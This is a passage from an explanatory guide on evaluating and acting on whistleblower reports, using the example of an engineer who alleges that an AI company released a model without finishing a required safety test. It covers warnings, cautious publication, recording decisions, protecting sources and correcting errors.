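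**Warn.** The recipient tells people who may be at risk, or who can reduce the risk, before it knows whether the claim is true. It could ask a government institute that tests AI models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to test whether the released model helps people make biological weapons. This would do little harm if the engineer is wrong. A public warning would do much more, and it would need evidence that the model is dangerous, which the engineer has never offered. A quick public warning would be easier to justify if an insider reported that criminals were using a flaw to steal customers' data, even with a 40% chance that the report was true.

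A newspaper can publish a story without making an accusation. It can report that the framework requires the test or results from a closely related model, that the system card mentions neither, and that the company says it used an earlier model but won't name it. These statements are true regardless of how the engineer got the screenshot. The story would be less exciting, but the newspaper would still be asking the company a fair question in public. The editor should still ask the engineer and the lawyer whether even this much could help the company identify the source.

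### Recording the decision and telling the source

A colleague who reads the file in a year should be able to see what the recipient knew, what it guessed and why it acted. An entry for the engineer's case might read:

> Claim 1 is that the longer test was unfinished on the released version when the company released it, which we estimate is 87% likely. Claim 2 is that this broke the safety framework, which we estimate is 43% likely, with a range of 7–78%. One insider reports seeing a status page, and a screenshot is consistent with that report but has not been authenticated. The company's reply doesn't dispute claim 1. We count all of the insider's evidence as one source. We decided to request test records for every model released from January to June, and rejected a public accusation because claim 2 is too uncertain. We would change our minds if the company showed that it had compared the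 two models before the release. Two people made this decision, and the next review is in 30 days.

The entry records the rejected option because critics will ask about it. It also separates the two claims, so that nobody quotes 87% as the chance that the company broke its policy. The inputs and ranges belong in an attachment. The College of Policing's *Evaluation* asks police to consider the risk to the subject of a report as well as to the source. A recipient should likewise consider the risk to the release manager, whom the file connects with an unproven rumour.

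Police staff make a second, "sanitised" version of a report before they share it. They store the original securely and link the two versions so that an authorised person can trace one to the other. The sanitised text must not reveal how close the source was to the events, but the grade can still reveal it. An A means that the source was a direct witness, and perhaps only six people saw the page. A recipient who shares the engineer's report should therefore consider leaving the grade out.

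Before the company can react to the decision, the recipient should tell the engineer what it will do, roughly when, and what the company might be able to infer. It shouldn't promise a result, since a records request can take months and may show that the company did nothing wrong.

The recipient should take the same care when telling the engineer that they won't pursue the information. They could say, "We aren't taking this further because we can't find out how similar the two models were," so that the engineer knows what is missing and is free to go elsewhere. But they shouldn't describe the missing evidence so precisely that the engineer feels invited to go and get it. "We couldn't verify your claims" sounds like an accusation of lying, and an engineer who gets no reply may keep waiting for an investigation that nobody has started.

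### Correcting a mistake

Suppose the newspaper had accused the company of a breach, and the company then produced a comparison of the two models from February, which an independent expert found sound. The engineer was right about the status page but not about the policy. The correction should say that the company had not completed the test on the released version but had met its framework's requirement in another way. Withdrawing the whole story would be another error, because the report about the incomplete test was accurate.

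The newspaper should place the correction where readers of the original will see it and send it directly to everyone who received the claim, including any regulator or legislator. Defense HUMINT skipped this step with the fabricator whose report had seemed to support Curveball's. The newspaper can reach all the recipients only if its file lists them.

A correction can endanger the source. If the newspaper writes "Our source misread a page in the testing software," the company will know where to look, so the newspaper should explain what it got wrong but not how it made the mistake. If the source made an honest mistake, the newspaper must still keep its promise of confidentiality. Deliberate fabrication may release it from that promise, but it should tell the source this before making the promise, and talk to a lawyer before naming anyone.

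Wrongly closing a report gets less attention than wrongly acting on one, because nobody demands a correction. If a regulator closes the engineer's report and the company later admits that the January model was too different, the regulator should reopen the file, tell the engineer and check whether it closed similar reports for the same reason. It should add the new finding to the old entry and leave the original estimate unchanged. A 7% estimate for a claim that turned out to be true isn't necessarily bad, since about seven in every hundred claims rated at 7% should be true. If three in ten turn out to be true, the staff need to work out which of their ratios was too low.
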